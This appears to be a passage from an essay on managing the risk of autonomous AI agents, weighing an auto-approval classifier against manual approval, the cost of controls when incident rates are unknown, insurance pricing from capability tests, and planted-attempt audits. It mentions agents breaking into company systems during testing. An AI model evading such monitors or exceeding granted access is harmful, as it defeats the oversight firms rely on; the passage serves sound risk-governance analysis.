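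Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind before making auto mode the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how the company compared the classifier with manual approval in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in adversarial tests and in real sessions. Auto mode did at least as well on every measure. Anthropic was testing its own product, and matching an average user who clicks through prompts is a low standard if such users miss a lot. But a firm choosing between the two can use the comparison without knowing how often agents attempt something dangerous.

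Weak evidence is not enough for decisions that depend on the absolute level of risk, such as how to price an insurance policy, whether to claim that an agent is safer than an employee, or whether to give an agent unsupervised access to a system where a single mistake could be fatal.

### Acting on severity and capability before rates are known

People who favour acting early can point out that the data would take a long time to collect. Suppose a control costs $100,000 a year and halves the chance of a $20 million incident. The control pays for itself if the chance without it is above 1% a year. To show that the chance is below 1%, a firm would need 300 years without an incident, even if it detected every incident. The firm therefore has to choose between adopting the control and going without it before it has that evidence.

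Testers can establish what an agent is capable of much more quickly. One run in which an agent breaks into a real company's systems proves that it can, and testers can create conditions that would rarely occur in ordinary use. Trout and colleagues argue that agents change too fast for insurers to rely on past losses, since the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. They recommend that insurers use performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data" and base prices partly on a customer's safeguards.

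The opposing argument is that severity alone can justify almost any restriction, because someone can imagine a disaster for almost any system. If the true chance of the $20 million incident is 0.01% a year, the control in the example costs $100,000 a year and prevents an expected $1,000 of harm. A firm that bought 50 such controls would spend $5 million a year to prevent $50,000 of harm, and might neglect common failures that cost it more. An agent's capability doesn't establish the risk either, since the agent may almost never attempt something it is able to do.

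Restrictions can also fail to make agents safer. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety, because experienced users tend to watch the agent and intervene when needed. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer restrictions, but its argument is plausible. Staff who find the approved agent too slow may also set up another one without telling the security team.

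The case for acting early is strong when a control gives up little and is easy to reverse, such as removing internet access that an agent doesn't use. It is weaker when a control gives up large benefits, such as banning agents from a hospital's administrative work. If a firm imposes such a restriction only because the possible harm is severe, it can state in advance what evidence would lead it to relax the rule. For example, it might allow agents to change live records once its controls have blocked all 299 realistic planted attempts and an audit of the riskiest runs has found no incidents.
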